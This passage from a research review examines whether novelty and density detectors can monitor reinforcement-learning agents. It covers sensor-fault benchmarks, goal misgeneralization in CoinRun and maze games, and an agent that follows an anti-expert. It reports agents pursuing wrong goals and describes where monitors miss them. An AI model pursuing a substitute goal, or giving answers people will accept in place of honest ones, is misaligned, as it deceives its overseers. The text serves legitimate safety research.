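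The paper separately addresses generative models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is novel depends on p(x | novel)/p(x), and p(x) alone gives no information about the numerator. The paper illustrates this with familiar data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and novel data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, ranks larger inputs as more novel and scores 0.921. But if the novel data had mean −2 instead, the wrong model would score 0.079 and the exact one would still score 0.855. The example therefore shows the benefit of knowing the direction of the novelty, but gives no reason to prefer bad density models when the direction is unknown.

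Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to ResNet-50 features of ImageNet, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix. Detection of new categories improved steadily. Ding and colleagues had found the opposite with diffusion models on DINOv2 features, where models that fitted familiar data better also detected novelty better. Both results can be right, because the experiments used different encoders and different ways of worsening the fit. But a designer can't assume that a better likelihood on familiar data means better novelty detection.

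Computing the score in a compressed space doesn't always help. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that works on a compressed version of each picture. Its score failed badly on pictures of textures but did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals. The compressed version has to retain enough detail to rebuild the picture, so the model can accurately reconstruct textures it never trained on.

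Li and colleagues conclude that a generative model should ideally describe only the attributes that separate familiar from novel inputs. Suppose the familiar data cover 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats overall. A model that captures the frequency of each breed makes every dog look 100 times less probable than every cat. To detect other animals, the model should record only "dog" or "cat", but a user who wants to detect new breeds needs it to record the breed as well. The right level of detail depends on what the user means by novel, which can't be determined from the familiar data.

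### What familiar data alone can teach

Learnability theory studies whether any algorithm could learn to detect novelty from familiar examples, so its limits apply to density scores as much as to classifiers. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider a learner that can draw any number of familiar examples but no novel ones, and is told only which combinations of familiar and novel distributions are possible. They prove that it can fail even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap, so that a perfect rule exists. However many examples the learner has, infinitely many combinations remain consistent with them, including some with novel inputs in the gaps between the examples. A rule that detected the novel inputs in all of these combinations would reject too much familiar data.

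Learning becomes possible under either of two further assumptions. The first is that every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones. The learner can then accept everything within τ of a training example. It never accepts a novel input, and with enough examples it rejects few familiar ones. The second is that the familiar density changes gradually, at no more than a known rate. The density is zero wherever novel inputs occur, so it must stay low nearby. The learner can therefore estimate the density and accept the regions where it is high enough, as in Bishop's scheme but with a guarantee. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, a fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution that meets the conditions.

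A change of coordinates can break either assumption. A gap from 0 to 0.1 in x, for example, shrinks to 0.001 in x³. Covering the familiar region with small balls also takes far more examples as the number of dimensions grows, which favours a short list of features over thousands of pixels. In this theory, good features help because they can widen the gap and shrink the familiar region.

Physicists who search collision data for unknown particles face the same limit. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) notes that no statistical test can have power against every alternative. It recommends building physically motivated assumptions into each search and running several searches with complementary assumptions. Bhuyan's combination of encoders follows the same logic.

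### Features that keep what matters to the goal

The features used to monitor an agent have to preserve the information relevant to its intended goal. A monitor for CoinRun should flag levels where the coin is away from the end wall, but not levels that only have an unfamiliar background. If the features don't record the coin's position, no density fitted to them can recover it.

An encoder trained to recognise objects in photographs may be a poor choice, because recognition works best when the encoder represents a coin similarly despite changes in its position. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design image networks to cope with such changes, which conflicts with using those networks to detect them. The agent's own features are another option, but they may omit the coin if the agent never needed it to earn reward.

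A designer could instead use the distance from the coin to the end wall as the only feature. That distance was close to zero throughout training, so almost any detector would flag a misplaced coin. But someone who knows to measure it could vary the coin's position during training. A compromise is to use a list of every object's position. This includes the coin without anyone having to single it out, though ordinary variation in the positions of monsters and obstacles may then hide a change in the coin's position.

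Bhuyan's test on altered familiar images suggests a check before deployment. The designer can take frames from training levels, move or delete one object at a time, and see whether the score changes by more than it normally varies between familiar frames. If removing an object barely affects the score, the monitor can't detect changes to that object. The check needs no examples of the agent going wrong, but it covers only the objects and changes that someone thinks to try.

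## How well do detectors catch sensor and dynamics faults in agents?

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, unlike an image classifier's outputs. For example, a lander that fires its engine too late will soon record speeds it never reached in training. An agent's inputs form a sequence, so a monitor can compute the density of a single state, a transition between states, or a longer stretch of behaviour.

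### States, transitions and trajectories

Let s_t be the state the agent observes at step t, and a_t the action it takes there. If the state contains everything that matters for what happens next, the log-density of a whole recording is

log p(s₀) + Σ log π(a_t | s_t) + Σ log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The first term covers the starting situation, and the second covers the policy π. The third covers the dynamics, the rules for how an action turns one state into the next. For a robot, these rules are the laws of physics and the workings of its motors.

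A state density scores each s_t separately, so it ignores their order. A transition density scores only the terms in the last sum. A window score evaluates several consecutive readings together, usually after reducing them to a few statistics.

The choice of density matters when a fault leaves every reading plausible. Suppose a lander descends steadily and its sensor reports heights of 10, 9, 8 and 7. The sensor then develops a three-step delay, so it next reports 9, 8 and 7. All of these heights are familiar, so a state density doesn't detect the fault. The jump from 7 to 9 is an improbable transition, but it happens only once. After that, the transitions look normal again, and the only evidence of the fault is that the delayed readings don't quite match the engine commands.

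### Nine faults in a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a spacecraft in the game LunarLander. The agent observes eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rate of rotation, and two for whether each leg is touching the ground. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 clean flights of up to 500 steps, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine faults. Every fault began a third of the way through.

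The table gives the best detector for each fault. PEDM, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, uses several networks trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. It scores a transition by the distance between the real next state and the nearest prediction sampled from the networks. Kernel density estimation (KDE) estimates the density of states by placing a small bump of probability on every training state and adding up the bumps.

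| Fault | What changes | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in all readings | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings drop to zero at random | Window statistics | 0.998 |
| Correlation break | Some readings appear in shuffled order | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and spread out | KDE | 0.997 |
| Observation delay | Readings arrive several steps late | PEDM | 0.697 |
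| Stuck actuator | The engine often repeats an old command | KDE | 0.919 |
| Dynamics scaling | Every movement is too large | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Gradual drift | The same, building up over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | The same, but only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |

Averaged over the nine faults, KDE scored 0.730, the window statistics 0.839 and PEDM 0.874. KDE did best on the regime switch, which pushes the readings directly out of their usual range. It succeeded less directly with the stuck actuator, by detecting the unfamiliar positions and speeds that the engine fault causes in the lander. Mittag and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that a state density can identify an actuator fault. Catching 95% of the faulty steps would also trigger false alarms on 51% of the clean ones.

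Detection also depends on the size of the fault. PEDM scored only 0.608 when each movement was 15% too large, but 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their proper size.

The first five faults in the table alter the recording after the flight ends. The agent never receives the bad readings, so they don't affect how it flies. For these faults, the benchmark measures whether a detector notices corrupted data, not whether it predicts a crash.

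### Scores that drift with time

A detector can appear to catch faults when it only distinguishes late steps from early ones. Readings change as a flight proceeds, and a model's errors may grow near the ground. If every fault begins at step 166, any score that rises with time will be higher after the fault than before it.

Mittag and colleagues tested whether detectors score late steps differently from early ones even when there is no fault. They took clean flights, labelled everything after step 166 as faulty and computed the AUROC, which should be 0.5 if timing has no effect. A detector based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge scored 0.812, and PEDM and four others scored between 0.64 and 0.68. KDE scored 0.376, which means it tended to rate late steps as less novel than early ones, perhaps because many landers were by then still on the ground.

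The main results avoid the problem by comparing each step of a faulty flight with the same step of a clean flight from the same random seed. With this comparison, the trajectory-divergence detector's average fell from 0.901 to 0.539, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. A deployed monitor has no matching clean flight to compare with, so its designer has to set a threshold that allows for drift.

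A high AUROC also didn't guarantee a timely alarm. The researchers set PEDM's alarm threshold at its highest score on held-out clean data. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 with dynamics scaling, but took an average of 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise the alarm. It never raised the alarm with action-conditioned dynamics.

### Six environments and a better transition score

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extends this narrow test of one lander with one policy to fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each environment. The new environments include three simulated walking or running bodies, a two-link pendulum called Acrobot and a simplified version of the game Breakout. The researchers chose the severity of each fault before running any detector,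 so the choice could not favour a particular detector.

Noise, dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator met their criteria in every environment. On these four faults, KDE averaged 0.715 and PEDM 0.917. KDE's average is low partly because it estimates density poorly in high dimensions, where it needs far more data. On Humanoid, whose state has 45 numbers, KDE scored 0.666, while the distance from a single fitted Gaussian (the Mahalanobis distance) scored 0.959. KDE's average therefore understates how well a good state density could detect these faults.

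Better estimation would not help with every fault, however. The table shows some of the harder ones, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Environment and fault | KDE | Single Gaussian | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, observation delay | 0.509 | 0.504 | 0.733 |
| LunarLander, gradual drift | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.729 |
| LunarLander, dynamics scaling | 0.602 | 0.545 | 0.790 |
| Acrobot, dynamics scaling | 0.554 | 0.537 | 0.948 |
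| Acrobot, action-conditioned dynamics | 0.507 | 0.501 | 0.622 |
| Breakout, observation delay | 0.481 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| Breakout, dynamics scaling | 0.784 | 0.835 | 0.727 |

Delayed readings are real readings from a few steps earlier, so even a perfect state density would score them as almost normal. A state density can detect altered physics only after the change has moved the agent into unusual states. This evidently happened in Breakout, where both state scores beat PEDM, but hardly at all in Acrobot.

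The researchers' own detector, ACTI, had the best average AUROC, 0.958, over the four common faults. It compares how likely each transition is forwards in time with how likely it is backwards. Using the forward likelihood alone made no significant difference to the AUROC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner, and the researchers recommend that version.

The forward version is a density score for transitions. A network predicts how the state will change, and e is the difference between the real change and the prediction. With Σ for the covariance of these errors on clean data, the novelty of a transition is

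−log q(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) = ½ eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e + constant

The detector then measures how far this value lies, in either direction, from its clean average at the same time step, divides that distance by the clean standard deviation, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. This is much like a typicality test on transitions. In tests of ACTI at middle severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using a single step raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and delayed the alarm by four steps. Correcting for the time step added 0.009 to the AUROC.

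Including the action added only 0.010 on average. Mittag and colleagues point out that their policies nearly always take the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information beyond the state. The gain was 0.09 in an earlier trial with one policy, which compared steps before and after the fault within the same episode. When the researchers repeated the null test, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, falsely detected faults in clean episodes.

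Alarm delays in this study were much shorter than on the original benchmark, at 12.5 steps for PEDM and 47.2 for KDE, but PEDM's delay is weak evidence of a usable warning. The thresholds allowed false alarms on about 5% of clean steps. If false alarms occurred independently, a useless detector would raise one within about 20 steps on average, and the study would count it as a detection.

### Noise with a pattern in time

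A smudge on a camera lens causes much the same error in every frame. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that benchmarks neglect such faults because they usually add fresh random noise at each step. Their noise instead depends on its own past:

Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + ε_t

Here ε_t is fresh noise and φ controls how much of the previous error carries over. In a second version, the error carries over from two steps back. The researchers call it a sensory anomaly when they add the noise to the agent's observations, and a semantic anomaly when they add it to the underlying state. "Semantic" refers to a change in the dynamics, not in the agent's goal.

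One-step prediction errors detect this kind of noise poorly, because if two consecutive readings are both 5 units too high, the change between them is still correct. The researchers' detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics for each state variable over a window of readings. It passes them to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that are easy to separate from the rest as novel.

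*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cuts the 794 statistics to two: the mean of a ten-step window, and a measure of how closely the latest reading resembles the previous nine. On a cart-and-pole task with noisy observations, DEEDEE's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.96, DEXTER's from 0.81 to 0.93 and PEDM's from 0.51 to 0.62. Training took about 2 seconds for DEEDEE and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

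Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects patterns in time when neither statistic measures them directly. It probably does so partly because averaging reduces independent errors more than persistent ones. Averaging over ten steps reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to 32% of its original value, but with φ = 0.95 it falls only to 92%. The window mean therefore varies about three times as much, even if single readings vary no more than before. A density fitted to window means would detect this change, while one fitted to single readings might not.

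PEDM did far better than DEEDEE on some changes in physics. On a robot arm called Reacher, PEDM's AUROC was at least 0.95 for four of five severe changes to the arm's actions, mass or external forces, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for DEEDEE. The results on a second arm, Pusher, are harder to trust. DEEDEE scored 0.84 or 0.85 in eight of ten tests, and PEDM scored exactly 0.80 in seven, with little difference between minor and severe faults. These tests compare steps before and after the fault in the same episode, so drift during the episode could produce such uniform scores. DEXTER and its variant passed the null test in the six-environment study, but that study did not include Pusher.

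### Robots that see

Most of the detectors so far work on short lists of numbers. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) monitored robot arms that had learned tasks by imitating human demonstrations. Their system, FAIL-Detect, fits a flow to the observations in successful demonstrations. Each observation combines features from the camera images with the positions of the robot's joints and grippers.

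Xu and colleagues compared two scores from the same flow. The first is the full log-density. The second maps an observation to the noise space and takes its squared distance from the origin, ‖z‖², which amounts to dropping the volume term from the flow's density formula. They drop this term because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions. That term also gave images of house numbers their high likelihood under a flow trained on photographs. The second score was the most consistent of those they tried, ranking among the best three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on real robots.

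FAIL-Detect also accounts for drift. It computes the average score of successful runs at each time step, then sets a threshold far enough above that average that about 95% of new successful runs stay below it at every step. The 5% false alarm rate therefore applies to whole runs, which is much stricter than allowing false alarms on 5% of steps.

Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures are optimistic because they use the best score for each test, chosen afterwards. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. Many alarms coincided with the failure, such as the moment a part slipped out of the gripper. These alarms are useful for stopping the robot but don't give advance warning.

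The real robots could succeed in unfamiliar conditions. In one test, the towel the robot had to fold started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, and the robot still succeeded in 58% of runs. With thresholds set on ordinary runs, most of the detectors flagged too many successful runs in such conditions, in some cases nearly all of them. Resetting the threshold with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a designer who can collect those runs already knows what has changed. Xu and colleagues add that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

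Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, build the detector into the policy of a walking robot that navigates by camera. They train the policy to compress each image into a small set of hidden variables z, keeping what it needs to choose an action and otherwise keeping z close to standard Gaussian noise. The novelty score is the divergence from that noise:

½ Σ (μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − log σ_i²)

where μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation the network assigns to the i-th hidden variable. The test set had 180 ten-second recordings, half of which ended in a blacked-out camera, a blocked path or an obstacle suddenly close by. The built-in score separated these from normal recordings better than a normalizing flow fitted to the images. The blackouts may have contributed to the flow's poor result, since flows trained on photographs assign very high likelihood to blank pictures.

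The robot detected every blackout and blocked path and 90% of the sudden obstacles in 20 live trials of each failure. But keeping only what the policy needs in the agent's features could make a CoinRun monitor worse, because it adds pressure to leave out the coin.

### The goal stays the same

None of these faults changes the agent's intended goal. The lander should still land in the same place, and the robot should still fold the towel. The tests therefore concern possible capability failures, and an agent could go through all of them without revealing that it had learned the wrong goal.

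By contrast, moving the coin in CoinRun doesn't change the rules by which the character runs and jumps, or the policy that chooses its actions. If we count the level's layout as part of the state, the novelty is entirely in the first term of the trajectory's log-density, log p(s₀), which a transition score leaves out. A learned dynamics model might predict badly near a coin in an unfamiliar place, but this isn't guaranteed. The only transition sure to be new is the character touching the coin in the middle of a level, which is what the designers wanted.

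## Which shifts lead an agent to the wrong goal, and are they improbable inputs?

An agent can finish training with the wrong goal because reward depends only on what the agent does. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, an agent earns the same reward for pursuing either one, and nothing in the data favours the goal its designers intended.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes how, in learning systems generally, two settings of a network's parameters can do equally well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of rule it learns most readily.

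Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or can be achieved more often. In their maze game Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys nearly always led to reward. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

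Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's instrument readings, and people reward the answers they judge correct. If those judgements are always right during training, giving the answers people will accept earns the same reward as answering honestly.

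### Improbable inputs and distinguishing situations

Whether a situation is distinguishing (the intended and learned goals call for different behaviour in it) depends on the two goals, while an input's probability depends on the training data. All four combinations occur:

| | Both goals call for the same behaviour | The goals call for different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | A new CoinRun level with the coin at the end wall | A jammed wind gauge reports "no wind" |
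| Improbable input | A weather report from a hotter country | A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle |

The weather examples adapt two shifts that Friedl and colleagues describe. In the first, the system trains on temperatures with a mean of 10°C and a standard deviation of 5°C, then receives reports from a country where the mean is 20°C and the standard deviation is 4°C. A detector that accepts the central 95% of training temperatures would flag about half of the new ones. But the thermometer works, so the system should give the same answer whether its goal is to repeat the readings or to describe the weather.

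In the second case, the wind gauge jams and always reports "no wind", so repeating the reading gives the wrong answer on a windy day. Because calm days are common, a single report of no wind looks ordinary. A density model might flag that calm air doesn't fit the other measurements, or that the calm has lasted for weeks, but only if its input includes that information.

A density-based alarm responds to improbable inputs (the bottom row of the table), but a designer worried about wrong goals needs an alarm that responds to shifts that lead the agent to the wrong goal (the right-hand column). How well a density-based alarm can serve that purpose depends on how many of the shifts in deployment fall in the bottom-right cell.

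### When training includes a few distinguishing levels

In CoinRun's standard training set, the coin is always at the end of the level. Real training data are rarely so uniform, and may include a few situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of including a few such situations in training.

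A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the intended one. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal has a return (total discounted reward) on the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

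Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it finds one whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The paper proves that if α ≤ ε, training could find a policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere and loses more than βC in deployment. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 1%, β = 100% and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to find such a policy.

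To find out whether it happens in practice, the researchers trained agents in three maze games:

- In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese lies in the top-left corner, except in distinguishing levels, where it can lie on any open square.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish share a square, except in distinguishing levels.
- Their version of Keys and Chests has 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones.

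α ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, which samples levels at random, agents in the first and third games kept the wrong goal until α reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, agents learned the right goal at 1%. The failing agents still did well on ordinary levels and capably pursued the substitute goal on distinguishing ones, so they had not lost their skills.

An agent in Cheese in the Corner trained for 200 million steps, or about 1.6 million levels at the study's settings. At α = 1%, it therefore encountered the cheese outside the corner in roughly 15,000 levels and still learned to go to the corner. In CoinRun, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. In their maze game, however, the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region where the cheese could appear was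 quite large.

For a detector fitted to the same data, these levels are rare but familiar. Cheese in the Corner is simple enough to work out how a perfect density model would score them. The maze has 13 × 13 squares, and each square other than the cheese's corner is a wall with probability 25%. A wall costs 2 bits to encode and an open square 0.4 bits, so the novelty score of ordinary levels varies with the number of walls, with a standard deviation of about 8.9 bits. Moving the cheese out of the corner adds, on average,

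log₂((1 − α)/α) + 7.8 bits

The first term is the number of bits added because the cheese is somewhere unusual. The 7.8 bits account for which square the cheese is on and whether the corner now holds a wall. The table shows how many of the distinguishing levels score above a threshold that 1% of ordinary levels exceed, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Share of training levels with displaced cheese (α) | Average increase in novelty score | Displaced cheese detected |
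|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 24.4 bits | 66% |
| 0.1% | 17.8 bits | 37% |
| 1% | 14.4 bits | 24% |
| 10% | 11.0 bits | 14% |

If α is zero, a perfect model gives every displaced cheese a density of zero, so the detector catches them all. About 16 such examples in all of training (α = 0.001%) make it miss a third of them. At α = 1%, the detector misses three quarters, and the standard agent still pursues the corner. Adding examples therefore weakens the detector long before it corrects the agent. A fitted model would add its own errors to these figures.

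As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose selecting training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods they tried taught the right goal at α = 1%. The strongest method, which could edit levels and calculate the best possible return exactly, worked in all three games at every positive α they tested. When the edits could create new distinguishing levels, regret-based training could prevent the failure even at α = 0. But in Keys and Chests, the same editing method did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the best return from experience.

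Regret measures how much reward an agent loses on a level by pursuing the wrong goal, which is much more useful to a designer than the level's rarity. A level with an unusual number of walls gets a high novelty score, but if the cheese is in the corner, an agent that heads for the corner has no regret. However, calculating regret requires a reliable reward signal for the level, and the remedy assumes that designers can train the agent on high-regret levels before deployment.

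### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

A designer could also try to predict the wrong goal from the agent's training history. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tests this with agents that learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Some then trained on a different target. The study began with 108 such agents and added 190 that trained with a distracting object in the maze. It tested each agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 episodes.

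The agents' choices were largely consistent. A model that gave each object a single score per agent predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of pairs held out from the fitting. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second target didn't have.

To predict these preferences from training alone, the study assumes that an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the target's value to a fixed level, 1/τ, and some of that value spills over to objects with similar features. For an agent that starts with all values at zero and trains fully on target g, another object o gets the value

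v(o) = (1/τ) × (oᵀMg)/(gᵀMg)

Here o and g are lists of ones and zeros that record which features each object has. M is a table of similarities between features, which the study fits once for all agents. Its diagonal entries show how strongly each feature drives what the agent learns: 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond.

With the fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross a value of 0.90 and a red plus sign 0.42, so the agent should prefer the blue cross, which has the same shape as the training object. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond 0.60 and a red plus sign 1.04, so this agent should prefer the red plus sign, which has the same colour. The trained agents showed the same contrast between crosses and diamonds.

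The full model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs where the agent had a clear preference. Without the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, this fell to 79.0%. The model's average error, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assuming that all outcomes are equally likely. Fitting scores directly to each agent's observed choices gave 0.092, the lowest error possible for any model with one score per object. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the two-stage agents fairly well, with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assuming equal likelihood.

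These results come from one type of network and one training algorithm in simple mazes, with a single run for each training sequence, so the feature strengths may not carry over to other settings. Shape usually mattered more than colour in this study, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

The prediction uses information that a density score doesn't contain. A blue cross and a red plus sign each share one feature with a red cross, and a maze that contains both is unfamiliar whichever one the agent prefers. A designer could learn from a novelty alarm that the maze is unfamiliar, but not where the agent will go. The preference model could predict where it will go, at least for objects whose features someone has already listed, and so help the designer choose which unfamiliar situations to test first.

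### When every frame looks familiar

The clearest case of an agent pursuing the wrong goal while its view looks ordinary involves a second agent. The Cultural General Intelligence Team's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world with obstacles. The agent earns a point for visiting the next sphere in the correct order and loses one for a wrong visit. The order is random in each episode and hidden from the agent. During training, a scripted expert that knows the order is often present, so the agent learns to follow the expert and to remember the route after the expert leaves.

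*Goal Misgeneralization* tested this agent with an anti-expert that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy, even though it receives its past rewards as an input and so had evidence that something was wrong. Many examples of goal misgeneralization are artificial, but in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say they did not design this one.

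The agent observes the world through a 14 × 14 grid of simulated laser rays. Each ray returns the type and distance of the object it hits and, for spheres, the colour. An anti-expert produces the same readings as an expert, so a density fitted to single observations cannot distinguish the two. The anti-expert's whole route can also look normal. With five spheres, for example, it can go wrong at every step by following an order that would be correct in another episode.

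It is unusual for the agent to follow its partner and repeatedly lose points. To detect this, a monitor must score the partner's movements and the agent's rewards together over several visits. Suppose the agent sometimes strays when following a real expert, so that each visit has an independent 5% chance of a penalty. One penalty is then weak evidence, but three in a row would have a probability of 1 in 8,000 with a real expert. The alarm would come after three wrong visits, which is acceptable in a game but too late if the first mistake causes the harm.

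A monitor that scores long windows may also react to the wrong change. In training, the expert left at random during the episode, but in the test the partner stayed to the end. The monitor could score that difference alone as improbable, even when the partner is a real expert whom the agent is right to follow.

*Goal Misgeneralization* also reports a test in which the agent's view was flipped vertically and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. The flip should be much easier to detect, since the ground appears overhead in every observation, but the result is a capability failure. For this agent, a density score on single observations would probably detect the harmless failure but miss the one that accumulates penalties.

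The agent's own success can also create the shift. In another game from the same paper, an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy them. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around and learned to value shields. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. A screen without monsters contains only familiar objects, and fewer of them, so its plain likelihood score might be higher than usual. Agents trained on 100-step episodes saw enough of these screens to learn the right goal.

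### How much does a misplaced coin add to the score?

A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level is both improbable and distinguishing, so a density score should detect it more easily than the anti-expert. A rough calculation suggests that a score for the whole frame would still miss it. The screen has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 values. If the coin covers 5 × 5 pixels, or 75 values, and each adds 3 bits more to the novelty score than the value it replaces, the misplaced coin raises the score by 225 bits.

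Assume also that the scores of ordinary frames have a standard deviation of 0.3 bits per value, or about 3,700 bits per frame, because some frames are busier than others. These numbers are guesses, not measurements. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is

Φ(225 / (3,700 × √2)) ≈ 0.52

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. At a threshold with 1% false alarms, the detector would flag about 1.2% of the frames with a misplaced coin.

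Making the coin more surprising hardly improves detection. If each of its values took 8 extra bits to encode, the same number needed to store the raw value, the AUROC would be 0.55. Reducing the variation between ordinary frames helps more, but only if the reduction is large. A complexity correction that cut the standard deviation to 45% of its original value would raise the AUROC only to 0.54, and a tenfold reduction would raise it to 0.67.

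Scoring small patches could do better, because variation in the rest of the frame would no longer hide the coin's effect. The monitor could divide the screen into 64 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and raise an alarm if any patch scores too high. If patch scores also have a standard deviation of 0.3 bits per value, or 58 bits per patch, a coin that falls inside one patch raises that patch's score by almost four standard deviations. The monitor then catches about 60% of misplaced coins at a false alarm rate of 1% per frame. But small patches probably vary more per value than whole frames do, since one may show empty sky and the next a monster. If the standard deviation is 1 bit per value, the monitor catches less than 2% of misplaced coins.

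The estimate for patches also assumes that the model receives enough of the surroundings to detect that the end wall is missing. A model given only the patch itself would add no bits.

A list of object positions avoids most of these problems, since the coin's distance from the end wall hardly varied in training. But scoring each object's position separately can miss a change in the number of objects. In the test levels of Keys and Chests, every key and chest can be in an ordinary place, so only a score that includes the number of each would detect the shift.

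## What happened when novelty detectors watched an agent with the wrong goal?

The estimate that a density score for the whole frame would miss a misplaced coin rests on guessed numbers, but experiments with other kinds of detector provide measured ones. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent with the wrong goal ask an expert for help whenever an alarm went off. Their results therefore show how much an alarm improves the agent's behavior, which AUROC doesn't measure.

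### An agent that can ask for help

Trinh and colleagues trained two agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the far right, and learned to run to the end. The second trained on levels with the coin in random places and learned to fetch it. The second agent stood in for a human supervisor who knows what to do in the new conditions.

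The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. If a trigger went off at any step, the expert chose that one action, and control went straight back to the agent. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and any other outcome earned nothing.

Asking for help takes the supervisor's time, but the value of that time varies between applications, so the researchers didn't subtract a penalty for asking from the reward. They recorded the ask-for-help percentage, the share of steps on which the agent asked, and compared the agent's rewards under different triggers at the same percentage. They set each trigger's thresholds at percentiles of its scores on ordinary levels, so the triggers used no information about the test levels.

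### Asking when the agent is unsure

The first five triggers measure how unsure the agent is about its next action. At each step, the policy network computes a number called a logit for every possible action, converts the logits to probabilities and draws an action at random. The agent asks for help when one of these values crosses a threshold:

- the highest probability is low
- the highest logit is low
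- the probability of the action it drew is low
- the logit of the action it drew is low
- the entropy of the probabilities is high.

The agent earned more reward with each of the five triggers than it did without help, even when it rarely asked for help, and the differences between the triggers were not significant. But most requests came too late. The agent usually asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, and it hardly ever asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level.

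Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise at the wall that there is no coin. This fits poorly with their later finding that the agent's features seem to leave out the coin. A simpler explanation is that the agent had plenty of practice at running right in the middle of a level but little at choosing actions at the wall, because training levels ended when the character touched the coin next to it.

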